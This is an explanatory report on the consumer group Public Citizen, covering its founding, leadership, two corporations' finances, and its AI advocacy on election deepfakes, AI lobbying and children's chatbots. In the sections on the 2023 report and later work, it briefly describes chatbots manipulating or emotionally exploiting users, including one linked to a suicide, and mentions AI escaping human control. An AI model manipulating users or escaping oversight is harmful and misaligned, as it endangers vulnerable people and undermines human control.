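# Public Citizen: its history, leadership, funding and work on artificial intelligence

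## Public Citizen's founding, structure, leadership and money

Public Citizen is an American consumer advocacy organization based in Washington, D.C. The lawyer Ralph Nader founded it in 1971, and Robert Weissman and Lisa Gilbert now run it as co-presidents. Its staff lobby Congress, petition federal agencies, publish research and bring lawsuits on subjects including drug prices, campaign finance, trade treaties and climate change. Public Citizen began working on artificial intelligence in 2023, and in November 2026 it and other nonprofits sued five AI companies. It operates through two legally separate corporations, one mainly for lobbying and one for research, public education and litigation. In the year to September 2025, one corporation's income roughly doubled and the other's grew by about a third.

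### From auto safety to Public Citizen

Nader became interested in car safety at Harvard Law School, after a crash injured one of his classmates. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) described how manufacturers resisted even simple safety improvements, and it treated road deaths more as a public health problem than as the fault of bad drivers. The book sold modestly until news broke that General Motors had hired private investigators to find damaging information about him. The scandal made Nader famous, and within a year President Johnson had signed two auto safety laws, according to an anonymous book review on the blog Astral Codex Ten (2023).

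Nader used his fame to recruit young lawyers from elite schools to his new Center for the Study of Responsive Law. A Washington Post columnist nicknamed them "Nader's Raiders". They first investigated the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices and which Nader thought was too close to the businesses it regulated. In their report, they accused its staff of absenteeism and incompetence, and Congress responded by giving the commission more power. Public Citizen still works in much the same way. It researches a problem, publicizes its findings, and then presses an agency or Congress to act, suing if that fails.

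Nader created Public Citizen to raise money for the Center and for his Public Interest Research Group, according to InfluenceWatch's *Public Citizen*, a critical profile on a conservative website that cites a New York Times story of June 2, 1971. Nader left the board in 1980. Joan Claybrook, who had run the federal auto safety agency under President Carter, was president from 1982 to 2009. Public Citizen (2026) still lists her as a director of the lobbying corporation on the masthead of its July/August newsletter. Relations with Nader cooled during her presidency, and InfluenceWatch dates the break to 2001, after critics had blamed his Green Party run for Al Gore's defeat.

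### Paul Sabin's criticism of the movement

The historian Paul Sabin argues in *Public Citizens*, the book reviewed in that contest, that Nader and his allies damaged what they were trying to improve. In the Astral Codex Ten reviewer's account of the argument, Congress gave federal agencies broad powers during the New Deal and left experts to use them. By the 1960s some agencies had come to serve the industries they regulated, so Nader stopped trusting them. The laws his movement pushed for, such as the Clean Air Act of 1970, set detailed mandates and deadlines and let citizens sue an agency that missed them. One of Nader's aides called such laws "government-proof".

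On this account, the trouble began when many others adopted the same methods. Of the first 77 lawsuits from the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund, an environmental group that copied Nader's methods, 70 were against the government. Each new procedure was defensible on its own, but together they slowed public projects of every kind. Businesses were best placed to use the procedures, and they now file almost ten times as many comments on proposed rules as public interest groups or individuals do. Once liberals, who had built the agencies, were also telling the public not to trust them, the agencies had few defenders left.

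The reviewer accepts much of Sabin's case but still thinks the movement did more good than harm and that people eventually learn to game any reform. Vietnam and Watergate would have greatly reduced trust in government even without Nader, and the Raiders' attack on the Federal Trade Commission left it stronger. Public Citizen's recent record is also hard to reconcile with the view that it weakens government. The 2025 cases that InfluenceWatch lists include suits to stop the Trump administration from closing the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the foreign aid agency USAID and a federal education research institute. Sabin's argument seems strongest as a narrower point about method. Because courts are much better at blocking government action than at creating programs, a movement that relies on them will win delays more often than new programs.

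### Weissman and Gilbert

Weissman became president on September 8, 2009, according to Public Citizen's *Robert Weissman*, a biography on file with the House of Representatives. He came from Nader's circle, having been an attorney at the Center for Study of Responsive Law since 1996. Over the same years he directed Essential Action, a corporate accountability group, and edited the *Multinational Monitor*, a magazine about multinational companies. He also worked on getting HIV drugs to poor countries. Public Citizen's current *Robert Weissman* page also lists a Harvard law degree. After the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision allowed unlimited corporate spending on elections, he started a campaign for a constitutional amendment to reverse it.

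Before becoming co-president in 2024, Gilbert directed Congress Watch, the Public Citizen division that lobbies Congress, then served as vice president of legislative affairs and, from 2020, as executive vice president. The masthead of Public Citizen's *Sept PC News 2024* (2024) lists her on both of the organization's boards. In Public Citizen's announcement of her promotion, Weissman praised her as a strategist, lobbyist and "master coalition builder" and said the two of them hoped to make the organization more effective "at a crossroads moment for America". Gilbert spoke of a growing awareness that the public needs stronger protection from corporate power. She founded two coalitions, the Declaration for American Democracy, with over 250 member groups, and Not Above the Law, with more than 100, and she runs a third that fights policy riders in budget bills.

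The announcement did not specify how Weissman and Gilbert would divide the work, but the tax filings give some indication. In the year to September 2024, Weissman spent about 7 hours a week on the lobbying corporation and 33 on the charity, while Gilbert spent 15 and 25, according to filing data in *Public Citizen Inc* on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit tax returns. The two bodies together reported paying Weissman about $284,000 and Gilbert about $200,000.

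### Two corporations

A charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code can offer donors a tax deduction, but lobbying cannot be a substantial part of its work, and it cannot support or oppose candidates. Donors to a "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4) get no deduction, but the organization can lobby without limit for its purpose and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity.

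Public Citizen comprises a 501(c)(4), Public Citizen, Inc., which is the original body from 1971, and a 501(c)(3), the Public Citizen Foundation, which dates from 1982. The two are under common control, share staff and costs, and reimburse each other, according to the notes to Public Citizen Foundation's *Financial Statements* for the year to September 30, 2025. Foundation directors concentrate on research and public education, and Public Citizen, Inc. directors on lobbying and organizing, according to Public Citizen's *About Us* page. In mid-2026 each board had ten outside directors, and only Weissman and Gilbert sat on both boards.

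Public Citizen, Inc. reported $29,761 of political spending in the year to September 2024, according to Siviq's reproduction of its Form 990, the annual return that tax-exempt organizations file. The law bars the Foundation from any such spending. In March 2026 Public Citizen still stated on its website that it takes no part in partisan politics and endorses no candidates. By July it had added "with rare exceptions", which is more consistent with the filing.

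Anyone can become a member of Public Citizen for $20, which includes the newsletter, but Public Citizen, Inc. stated on its tax return that it had no members or stockholders and that no such people could elect directors. Its *About Us* page gave a total of 500,000 "members and supporters" in March 2026 and 1 million in July, and neither version defined "supporter". It is unlikely that half a million new people paid $20 each within four months, so Public Citizen more likely changed the way it counts or added a large number of names to its mailing list. Either way, the figure measures the organization's reach rather than the number of people who pay dues.

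The divisions span both corporations. The table shows how much the Foundation spent on each division over three years, in millions of dollars. It does not include Public Citizen, Inc.'s spending on the same divisions.

| Division or activity | What it does | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Program | Climate, fossil fuels, nuclear power, renewables | 2.65 | 3.42 | 4.09 |
| Public information and education | Outreach and press work across all subjects | 2.69 | 2.51 | 3.56 |
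| Litigation Group | In-house public interest law firm | 1.85 | 1.90 | 2.35 |
| Publications | Periodicals, books and special reports | 1.61 | 1.42 | 1.28 |
| Health Research Group | Safety of drugs, food and medical devices | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Texas office | Energy, utilities and ethics in Texas | 1.22 | 1.61 | 1.11 |
| Access to Medicines | Drug prices and patents | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Congress Watch | Lobbying, money in politics, consumer protection | 3.05 | 2.44 | 0.33 |
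| Global Trade Watch | Trade agreements | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Management and fundraising | | 2.57 | 2.23 | 2.90 |
| Total | | 18.20 | 17.75 | 17.80 |

### The Foundation's accounts

The Foundation took in $26.7 million and spent $17.8 million in the year to September 30, 2025. Contributions were $15.2 million, or 57% of revenue, double the previous year's $7.5 million. Grants brought in $8.1 million (30%) and investments $2.5 million. The rest came from subscriptions ($0.8 million), court awards ($0.2 million) and a small amount of mailing list rental.

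The accounts contain no explanation for the doubling. The obvious possible explanation is Donald Trump's return to office, since the year ran from just before the 2024 election through the first eight months of the new administration, which Public Citizen sued repeatedly in those months. In a fundraising email, Public Citizen counted a November 4, 2025, case over student loan forgiveness as its 22nd against the administration. A few large bequests could produce the same jump in a single year, but revenue at Public Citizen, Inc. also doubled, which makes a surge of ordinary donors more plausible.

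The Foundation can spend contributions more freely than grants. Nearly all of the contributions came without conditions, but funders tied $7.0 million of the $8.1 million in grants to particular purposes or periods. So when the Foundation starts work on a subject that no grantmaker has asked for, as AI was in 2023, it has to use individual donors' money or general-purpose grants.

The Litigation Group cost $2.3 million, up from $1.9 million, and close to nine-tenths of that went on salaries, payroll taxes and benefits. The Foundation finished the year with a surplus of $8.9 million and net assets of $40.7 million, more than two years of spending. It could use about $31.9 million of those assets within twelve months. Its resources are tiny compared with those of the companies it is now suing, but they could pay for a small law firm's litigation for a long time.

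CharityWatch, an outside rater, calculates that 84% of Public Citizen's spending goes to programs. It counts as fundraising some mailings that charities may report as program work.

### Why Congress Watch spending fell

The Foundation's accounts show a drop in spending on Congress Watch that looks alarming. Congress Watch was the Foundation's largest program in the year to September 2023, at $3.0 million, but two years later it was down to $325,000. Its salaries fell from $1.43 million to $0.19 million, based on a comparison with Public Citizen Foundation's *Financial Statements* for 2023. Congress Watch also houses much of the AI policy work. Its staff include J.B. Branch, an AI governance and technology policy counsel whom Public Citizen's *PC News March 2026* (2026) profiled.

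Congress Watch still had a director, Joshua Miller, and at least one researcher in the summer of 2026. The Foundation has not explained why its spending on Congress Watch fell by $2.1 million, but Public Citizen, Inc. appears to have taken over some of the costs, since its own spending rose by $3.5 million in the same year. Funding a lobbying division through Public Citizen, Inc. makes more sense because that corporation can lobby without limit, and the Foundation had already started doing so. *Public Citizen Foundation Inc*, a profile that the grant-search service Grantable compiled from tax filings, lists a $475,000 grant from the Foundation to Public Citizen, Inc. for Congress Watch's research and education in the year to September 2024.

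Some of the change also looks like relabeling within the Foundation. In 2025 it recorded spending $476,579 of restricted gifts on Congress Watch's purposes, which is more than the whole Congress Watch line. Global Trade Watch has the same mismatch, with $336,329 of restricted money against $192,420 of spending. Some of the work must therefore be recorded under other headings, possibly public information and education, which grew by about $1 million. Without a 2025 breakdown by division from Public Citizen, Inc., it is impossible to tell how much went where. But it would be very strange if lobbying and policy staff had really been cut by 87% in the richest year either organization has had recently.

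Public Citizen, Inc. reported revenue of $16.6 million, expenses of $11.8 million and assets of $7.9 million for that year, according to the Form 990 figures in Grantable's *Public Citizen Inc*. The year before, it took in $8.4 million and spent $8.3 million. Together the two corporations now spend a little under $30 million a year, though that total counts some money twice because they make grants to each other.

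### The claim to take no corporate or government money

Public Citizen says in its newsletter that it accepts no government or corporate *grants*. On its website, including the *Annual Report* page, it makes the broader promise that it accepts no corporate or government *money*.

The bigger promise has at least one exception. In the year to September 2022, the Foundation recorded $742,500 of revenue from the forgiveness of a loan under the Paycheck Protection Program, the federal scheme that lent employers money to keep staff on during the pandemic and then forgave many of the loans. Many nonprofits did the same, and the sum was a one-off, but it was government money. Court awards are less clear. A judge can order a federal agency that loses a lawsuit to pay the winner's legal fees, so part of the Foundation's $211,175 in court awards in 2025 may have come from the Treasury. The accounts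 do not identify who paid. Most people would call such payments compensation for work done, and they hardly give an agency influence over the group that beat it.

Grantable's lists of Public Citizen's funders, drawn from tax filings, include many foundations but no ordinary companies. One labor union is among the larger donors to Public Citizen, Inc. The lists come from returns filed by grantmaking nonprofits, so a company's direct donation would not appear in them. CharityWatch's data can't rule out government funding either, because its lowest bracket runs from 0% to 24%.

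### The funders, and who pays for the AI work

Much of the Foundation's grant money comes from climate funders. Grantable's *Public Citizen Foundation Inc* funding profile records $20.0 million from 107 grantmakers between 2022 and 2025. The Sequoia Climate Foundation gave the most, $3.0 million, followed by the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund ($2.1 million), the ClimateWorks Foundation ($1.8 million), the United States Energy Foundation ($1.7 million) and the Sunrise Project ($1.2 million). All of these except Wellspring are climate or clean energy funders, and those four supplied 38% of the total. The Tides Foundation and the New Venture Fund each gave about $1 million. Both pass on money from other donors, whom the profile does not name.

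Public Citizen, Inc. draws more on democracy funders. Grantable's *Public Citizen Inc* funding profile records $9.9 million in grants between 2019 and 2025, led by Democracy Fund Voice ($2.3 million), the Sheila, Dave and Sherry Gold Foundation ($1.5 million) and the Open Society Action Fund ($1.4 million). InfluenceWatch emphasizes support from George Soros, who founded the Open Society network. That support comes to about $1.9 million across both organizations, a modest part of the total.

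No funder of the AI work is on the public record. The Foundation's accounts have no separate line for AI under spending or donor-restricted funds, and Public Citizen's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) reports the work on election deepfakes under its Democracy Program. None of the thirty most recent grants to the Foundation listed by Grantable mentions AI. The closest is $150,000 from the Ford Foundation for the Digital Trade Alliance, which works on consumer rights in trade agreements. The simplest explanation is that unrestricted donations and general grants, such as the $200,000 that the Hewlett Foundation gave in 2024, pay for the AI staff. An individual could still have earmarked a gift for AI without this being public, because US law does not require either corporation to publish its donors' names.

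## The 2023 report on generative AI and the staff that followed

Public Citizen's AI program began with a report published on April 18, 2023, less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The report, *Sorry in Advance!* (2023), by Rick Claypool and Cheyenne Hunt, catalogs harms from generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Claypool was a research director in the president's office, and Hunt was the Big Tech accountability advocate in Congress Watch. Hunt explained in *Public Citizen Report Sounds Alarm on Imminent Harms of Generative AI* that the title comes from a Snapchat notice, which warned users about the many deficiencies of the company's new chatbot and apologized for them in advance.

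### Technology work before 2023

Public Citizen had been writing about technology companies for almost a decade, mostly about their political power. In its November 2014 report *Google’s Rapidly Expanding Political Activity and Information Collection Systems*, it warned that Google was collecting so much data and gaining so much influence that it could become too powerful to hold accountable. It tracked the industry's lobbying and campaign contributions in a 2019 report, which it updated in 2021 with *Big Tech, Big Cash*.

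Jane Chung, who held the Big Tech post before Hunt, wrote the update. She had started her career at Facebook, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jane Chung*. She found that Facebook and Amazon had become the two biggest corporate lobbying spenders. In 2020 they spent nearly twice as much as Exxon and Philip Morris, according to the press release *Facebook, Amazon Are Now Corporate America's Two Biggest Lobbying Spenders*.

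Hunt joined Public Citizen in 2022. She investigated content moderation on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social media platform, and worked on a bill that would let Meta's shareholders fire Mark Zuckerberg. She also made TikTok videos about technology policy that drew more than 2 million likes. In Public Citizen's *Get to Know Cheyenne Hunt-Majer* (2022), she said she started most days with the breaking technology news and looked for a new angle on it. That habit may help explain how Public Citizen published a long report on ChatGPT so quickly.

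### The harms and the evidence for them

Claypool and Hunt sorted the harms into five groups:

- **Democracy.** Generative AI makes deceptive political content cheap to produce. When the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested Google's Bard chatbot, it got false and potentially harmful text in 78 of 100 attempts. Lobbyists could also use AI to imitate a flood of letters from constituents.
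- **Consumers.** Companies can collect intimate data from people who confide in chatbots, and criminals can clone voices. In 2022 fraudsters posing as relatives in trouble took more than $11 million. A Belgian man killed himself after six weeks of talking to a chatbot that professed love for him.
- **Inequality.** AI systems can repeat racial and sexual stereotypes, and abusers can use them to make fake pornography of real people. One teacher lost her job after parents found such images of her.
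- **Workers.** People labeling data for OpenAI through a contractor reportedly earned $1.32 to $2 an hour, and some in Kenya spent nine-hour shifts reading descriptions of sexual abuse and violence. Artists and writers had their work used for training without their consent, and AI could then replace them.
- **Environment.** Adding generative AI to search engines could require four to five times as much computing power, with a matching rise in carbon emissions.

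Claypool and Hunt compiled press reports, other people's studies and the AI companies' own statements, but did no experiments themselves. Some of their best evidence comes from the companies, because OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate when it acknowledged that GPT-4 could reinforce stereotypes and produce hate speech. But a collection of incidents can't show how often a harm happens, only that it can. The Bard test, for example, measured what someone could get the chatbot to produce by trying, which is useful for judging the risk of propaganda but not what an ordinary user would see.

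The report's evidence is also uneven. The scams and fake pornography had already happened, while much of the material on jobs and emissions was forecasts. At least one figure is badly wrong. Claypool and Hunt wrote that Alphabet lost $100 million in market value after a Bard mistake, when it lost about $100 billion. Still, they identified several problems early, including people's attachment to chatbots, the subject of two later Public Citizen reports.

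### The call for a pause

Claypool and Hunt wanted companies to hold off on rolling out generative AI widely until the government had safeguards in place. They thought the existing guidance was too weak because the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk guidelines were voluntary. They wanted rules that would require companies to test products before release, accept liability for harm and share the gains with workers who lost their jobs.

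More than 26,000 people had recently signed an open letter asking for a six-month halt to the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, according to *Experts Demand 'Pause' on Spread of Artificial Intelligence Until Regulations Imposed* on the progressive news site Common Dreams. Public Citizen's proposal had no time limit and mainly concerned the release of products rather than their training. In a separate set of recommendations, Public Citizen also asked for an extended pause on development. It wanted strict rules "with or without a moratorium".

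Claypool and Hunt did not specify who should order the pause or which safeguards would be enough to end it, which made the proposal hard for a legislator to act on. Public Citizen asked newspapers to support the idea and held a conference on April 27 with Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who wanted a new federal agency for AI, but no pause followed. The report's list of harms proved more useful than its call for a pause, because staff could later turn individual items into bills, petitions and further reports.

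The report set aside the possibility that AI could escape human control or kill everyone. Claypool and Hunt called such threats "more speculative" but thought slowing deployment would help with them too. Robert Weissman took much the same position that autumn in *The Risks of AI and What We Can Do* (2023), where he wrote that the frightening scenarios "can't be dismissed out of hand" but that other threats were more immediate and more certain. By February 2026 the emphasis had changed, and Public Citizen opened its report on AI lobbyists with warnings about human extinction before turning to chatbots, bias and jobs.

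### Branch and the other staff

Hunt left Public Citizen and ran for Congress in California's 45th district in the 2024 election, as Her Campus reported in *Cheyenne Hunt Is Using Her TikTok Platform To Highlight Her Run*. J.B. Branch later took over the Big Tech post. He was a teacher before he attended Georgetown Law, where he concentrated on juvenile justice, and then studied AI governance at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to Tech Policy Press' *J.B. Branch*. He had also advised the Justice Department, according to Lawfare's *J.B. Branch*, and helped build a system in Louisiana that automatically clears eligible criminal records from public view.

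While at Harvard, Branch went to a talk by Weissman on authoritarian governments and thought, "That guy might be on to something." Public Citizen happened to be hiring for the kind of job he wanted, he said in the group's interview *Get to Know J.B. Branch* (2026). He also said that the one thing he would change about technology policy was enforcement, and he rejected the idea that national security depends on winning an AI race.

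Branch's title has changed twice. He still had Hunt's old job, Big Tech accountability advocate, when he testified to a House committee on December 10, 2025 (Branch, 2025). By the spring of 2026 he was AI governance and technology policy counsel, and by August, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center listed him as Public Citizen's Director of Federal AI Governance and Technology Policy. The advocate job covered technology companies in general, so the new titles suggest that AI has become the main part of his work.

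Colleagues in other programs work on AI where it overlaps with their subjects. The table gives Branch's post as of August 2026 and the others' as of April, when Public Citizen's *Experts* page listed them.

| Name | Post | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| J.B. Branch | Director of Federal AI Governance and Technology Policy | Leads AI advocacy |
| Rick Claypool | Research director, president's office | Reports on generative AI and human-like chatbots |
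| Mike Tanglis | Research director, Congress Watch | Data on AI lobbyists |
| Jonah Minkoff-Zern | Co-director, Democracy Campaign | State efforts against election deepfakes |
| Rishab Bailey | Research director, Digital Trade Alliance | AI and privacy in trade rules |
| Tyson Slocum | Director, Energy Program | Power markets that supply data centers |
| Savannah Wooten | People Over Pentagon advocate | Military policy and spending |

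Slocum's and Wooten's biographies on that page do not mention AI, and Claypool's describes him as a specialist in corporate crime. Branch seems to be the only one of the seven whose job is mainly AI. Other staff may also work mainly on AI, since the page is not a full staff list and omitted Branch himself. But Public Citizen's AI program looks more like one specialist with part-time help from colleagues elsewhere in the organization than a separate department.

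This arrangement gives Branch access to people who already know the relevant regulators. For example, in comments on its *Trade Policy in the Digital Economy Hearing* page, Public Citizen objected to trade terms that would limit governments' power to make companies disclose their algorithms and source code. An AI specialist could easily miss such terms because they appear in trade agreements rather than AI bills.

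### Later reports

Most of the later reports expanded on topics in *Sorry in Advance!*. Later in 2023 Claypool wrote about chatbots that imitate people. Businesses "can't resist using these fake humans to manipulate consumers", he said in a statement that Common Dreams quoted. In February 2024 Public Citizen published "A.I. Joe", on military AI. *Sorry in Advance!* had already noted that the Pentagon had used AI-made faces in a propaganda campaign on Twitter and was exploring generative AI for help with decisions.

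"Counterfeit Companionship" (January 2026) covered AI companions, chatbots that companies market as friends or romantic partners. Claypool and Hunt had already described how users of one such chatbot, Replika, grieved when the company disabled its romantic features. In May 2026 Public Citizen published a paper on the use of AI in federal rulemaking, the process by which agencies write regulations. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern by July that AI would make it harder for agencies to explain and defend their decisions as the Trump administration cut regulations.

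### How Public Citizen counted AI lobbyists

The February 2026 report, *Generative Influence*, has more original data than *Sorry in Advance!* and is closer to Public Citizen's older work on technology companies. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists active in 2025 (26%) had lobbied on AI, up from 1,332 (11%) in 2022.

Lobbyists have to disclose their clients and the subjects they worked on. They must choose a broad category on the form, such as taxes or defense, and can mention AI only in a free-text description. Tanglis and O'Grady searched House filings from 2020 through 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and systems, and data centers, along with a few related terms such as "facial recognition". They counted a lobbyist for a given year if at least one of the lobbyist's filings that year matched. They took the total number of lobbyists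 from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics.

They also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with an AI client, because several clients often hire the same lobbyist. A lobbyist with five AI clients counts once in the number of lobbyists and five times in the number of pairings.

| Year | All federal lobbyists | AI lobbyists | Share | Clients lobbying on AI | Lobbyist–client pairs |
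|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 11,530 | 1,311 | 11% | 315 | 1,669 |
| 2021 | 12,189 | 1,269 | 10% | 283 | 1,617 |
| 2022 | 12,663 | 1,332 | 11% | 304 | 1,672 |
| 2023 | 12,913 | 2,210 | 17% | 594 | 3,555 |
| 2024 | 13,028 | 3,101 | 24% | 821 | 4,792 |
| 2025 | 13,699 | 3,570 | 26% | 1,024 | 6,110 |

The trend is convincing because Tanglis and O'Grady used the same search for every year, and the total number of lobbyists grew by only 8% between 2022 and 2025, while the number working on AI grew by 168%. Including vehicles and data centers did little to inflate the result, since 90% of the AI lobbyists in 2025 had mentioned AI itself. Lobbying on data centers grew fastest, from 68 lobbyists in 2022 to 406 in 2025.

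The 26% figure is easier to misread because a lobbyist who mentioned AI in one quarter, alongside a dozen tax and trade matters, counts the same as one who worked only on AI. The number of AI lobbyists rose by 2,238 over those three years, while the total number of lobbyists rose by only 1,036, so much of the growth probably came from established lobbyists adding AI to their existing work. Some may only have started using the term for work they were already doing. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the AI lobbyists they counted work on many issues.

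The count also doesn't show how much time or money went into lobbying on AI, or what the clients wanted. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist–client pairs in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). But the top 30 also included Walmart, the medical device maker Medtronic and the American Hospital Association, whose goals may be very different from an AI developer's. Defense companies such as Anduril may care more about selling AI to the government than about avoiding regulation.

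The report's summary wrongly describes the 1,448 lobbyists working for software companies as 30% of all AI lobbyists. The 1,448 figure counts lobbyist-client pairs, and the 30% covers only corporate clients. Software companies account for about 24% of all 6,110 pairs.

The search probably missed some lobbying too. A company that wrote "energy infrastructure" when it meant data centers would not show up. Neither would consultants who represent data center companies in proceedings at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, because lobbying disclosures don't cover that work.

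Tanglis and O'Grady went well beyond their data when they wrote that the surge in lobbyists had "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Companies would have hired more lobbyists once Congress began considering AI bills, whether or not the lobbying worked. To show that lobbying blocked regulation, someone would have to follow particular bills and find out who asked for which changes and which legislators agreed. The report instead ends with recommendations from Branch's testimony, first that Congress should reject blanket preemption, a federal law that overrides state AI laws.

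## Lobbying on deepfakes, state AI laws and Grok

Public Citizen's longest-running AI campaign is against election deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of candidates saying or doing things they didn't. It first asked a federal agency for a rule against them. While the agency stalled, it took the idea to state legislatures, and it later used the method it developed there to campaign on chatbots and health insurance. Much of this work came under threat when the Trump administration and Republicans in Congress set out to override state AI laws.

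### The petitions to the Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces federal campaign finance law. It often deadlocks because no party can hold more than three of its six seats. On May 16, 2023, four weeks after *Sorry in Advance!* came out, Public Citizen sent the FEC a *Petition for Rulemaking* (2023), a formal request to write or change a regulation. Public Citizen wanted the FEC to clarify that an existing ban on "fraudulent misrepresentation" covers deepfakes in campaign ads. On June 22 the commissioners split 3–3 on whether to invite public comment, so the petition failed. Those opposed doubted that the FEC had the authority and complained that Public Citizen had not cited the regulation it wanted to amend.

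Robert Weissman and Craig Holman, a Public Citizen lobbyist, answered both objections on July 13 in a *Second Submission* (2023). They cited the regulation and, to answer the objection about authority, attached a 2021 statement in which two of the sitting commissioners had discussed the ban in an enforcement case.

The statute forbids candidates and their agents from fraudulently misrepresenting themselves as "speaking or writing or otherwise acting for or on behalf of" a rival, on a matter that damages the rival. A forged letter on the rival's letterhead would clearly violate this rule. Weissman and Holman argued that a deepfake does too, because it shows the rival saying words that come from the opposing campaign, which has therefore spoken "for" the rival without permission. In their view, the deepfake is fraudulent because the campaign wants voters to believe the rival said words the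 rival never said. They excluded parody and prominently labeled deepfakes because neither deceives anyone.

The argument is clever, but it depends heavily on the word "for". A campaign that runs a deepfake ad under its own name is lying about what its opponent said, but it arguably isn't pretending to be the opponent. Except in fundraising, the ban also applies only to candidates and their agents, so an independent political group could have kept using deepfakes even if the FEC had accepted everything Public Citizen wanted.

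The second petition got further. The commissioners voted unanimously on August 10 to take comments, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Seeks Comment on AI Petition After Earlier Deadlock* (2023). But the FEC declined to write a rule in September 2024, as The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* describes. The agency instead issued an interpretation confirming that the ban applies whatever technology a campaign uses. The interpretation left open the hard question of whether faking an opponent's speech counts as speaking on the opponent's behalf, which must be decided case by case.

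### A model bill for the states

On November 20, 2023, while the FEC's answer was still pending, Public Citizen launched a public tracker of state deepfake bills, Common Dreams reported. It also began offering legislators a bill they could introduce.

The *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* applies to everyone, including independent groups. In the 90 days before an election, nobody may distribute a deepfake of a candidate or party that they know, or should know, is deceptive. A deepfake is legal if it carries a notice that AI generated or manipulated it, and satire doesn't need a notice. Candidates can ask a court to stop a deepfake of them. Fines run up to $1,000 for most violations and $10,000 for repeat offenders.

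Only five states had laws regulating election deepfakes before 2024. Montana became the 25th in May 2025, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, and Maryland became the 30th a year later, according to its *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Louisiana brought the total in Public Citizen's *Tracker* to 31 as of June 15, 2026, excluding Hawaii, where a court struck down the law, and Massachusetts, whose law expired. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counted 31 states in July, but it included laws that courts had blocked.

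Ilana Beller, who runs Public Citizen's state campaign, wrote in *Regulating AI in the States* (2025) that the organization had been "intimately involved" in enactments across the country. In Vermont, for example, she presented the case for the state's bill to legislators in February 2025, and it became law in March 2026. But California and Texas had acted in 2019, years before the campaign began. Much of the wording of Public Citizen's model bill, including the fill-in-the-blank disclosure notice, matches California's 2019 law, so a state with similar language could easily have copied it from California rather than from Public Citizen. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas went further than the model bill and banned deceptive deepfakes even when they are labeled, according to MultiState.

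It appears from the record that legislators in all of these states were already worried about deepfakes and that Public Citizen made it easier and faster for them to act.

### The free speech rulings

These laws have done badly in court. In 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked most of California's AB 2839, which Public Citizen had supported. The law let people sue over deceptive election content and required satirists to label their work. Mendez struck it down entirely on August 29, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They 'Kill the Joke'* (2025). In *Kohls v. Bonta*, he agreed that California had a compelling interest in fair elections but held that the law discriminated by content and viewpoint, fell outside the First Amendment's exception for fraud, and was not the least restrictive way to protect elections. Earlier that month, he struck down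 AB 2655, which required large platforms to block election deepfakes. The challengers relied on federal internet law as well as free speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*.

Hawaii was the next state to lose in court, when a federal judge ruled for the satirical website the Babylon Bee on January 30, 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026).

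The Montana case involved much cruder material. A political committee had mailed flyers with photos of candidates altered to add pride flags and preferred pronouns, and three candidates complained to the state. On September 16, 2026, Judge Susan Watters held that the law was probably unconstitutional because it was too broad for its purpose, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. Her order protects only the committee and its treasurer, the former legislator Dan Bartel, so Montana can still enforce the law against others. Lutey (2026) reported in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the order freed them to run their planned general election ads.

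Minnesota's law is still in force. An appeals court refused to block it in February 2026 because the legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The ruling did little to settle whether the law violates free speech rights.

Weissman responded to the first California ruling in *California Court Decision Misses the Mark on the Threat of Political Deepfakes*. He argued that answering false speech with more speech, the remedy judges usually prefer, fails for deepfakes because a candidate would have to ask voters not to believe their own eyes and ears. He concluded that a label is the mildest remedy that works. He also blamed features peculiar to the California law, such as its font-size rules and its labels for satire.

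The model bill avoids both of those features, but I don't expect that to be enough everywhere. Hawaii's law covered only people who acted recklessly and was still struck down, while the model bill also covers people who merely *should have known*. Its definition includes any realistic alteration that leaves a "fundamentally different understanding" of a candidate, which could easily include Montana's flyers. A bill limited to fabricated speech or conduct would fit Weissman's argument better.

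### Chatbots and health insurance

By late 2025 Public Citizen had written five model bills on AI, and its *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers* page now covers seven subjects, including chatbot toys and smart glasses. It wrote the model bill on children's chatbots with the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group. That bill deals with chatbots that foster emotional dependence in children, a broader problem than chatbots that encourage suicide or violence.

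Eleven states had enacted laws on children and chatbots by June 23, 2026, based on the entries in Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*. Public Citizen grades each bill by how much it protects minors, and most of the enacted laws cover only "extreme harms". Washington's is the only enacted law it lists as protecting minors from manipulative features without qualification. Fourteen other bills in that category failed in 2026. Georgia's law covers some manipulative features, and Tennessee made it illegal to train a chatbot to be manipulative.

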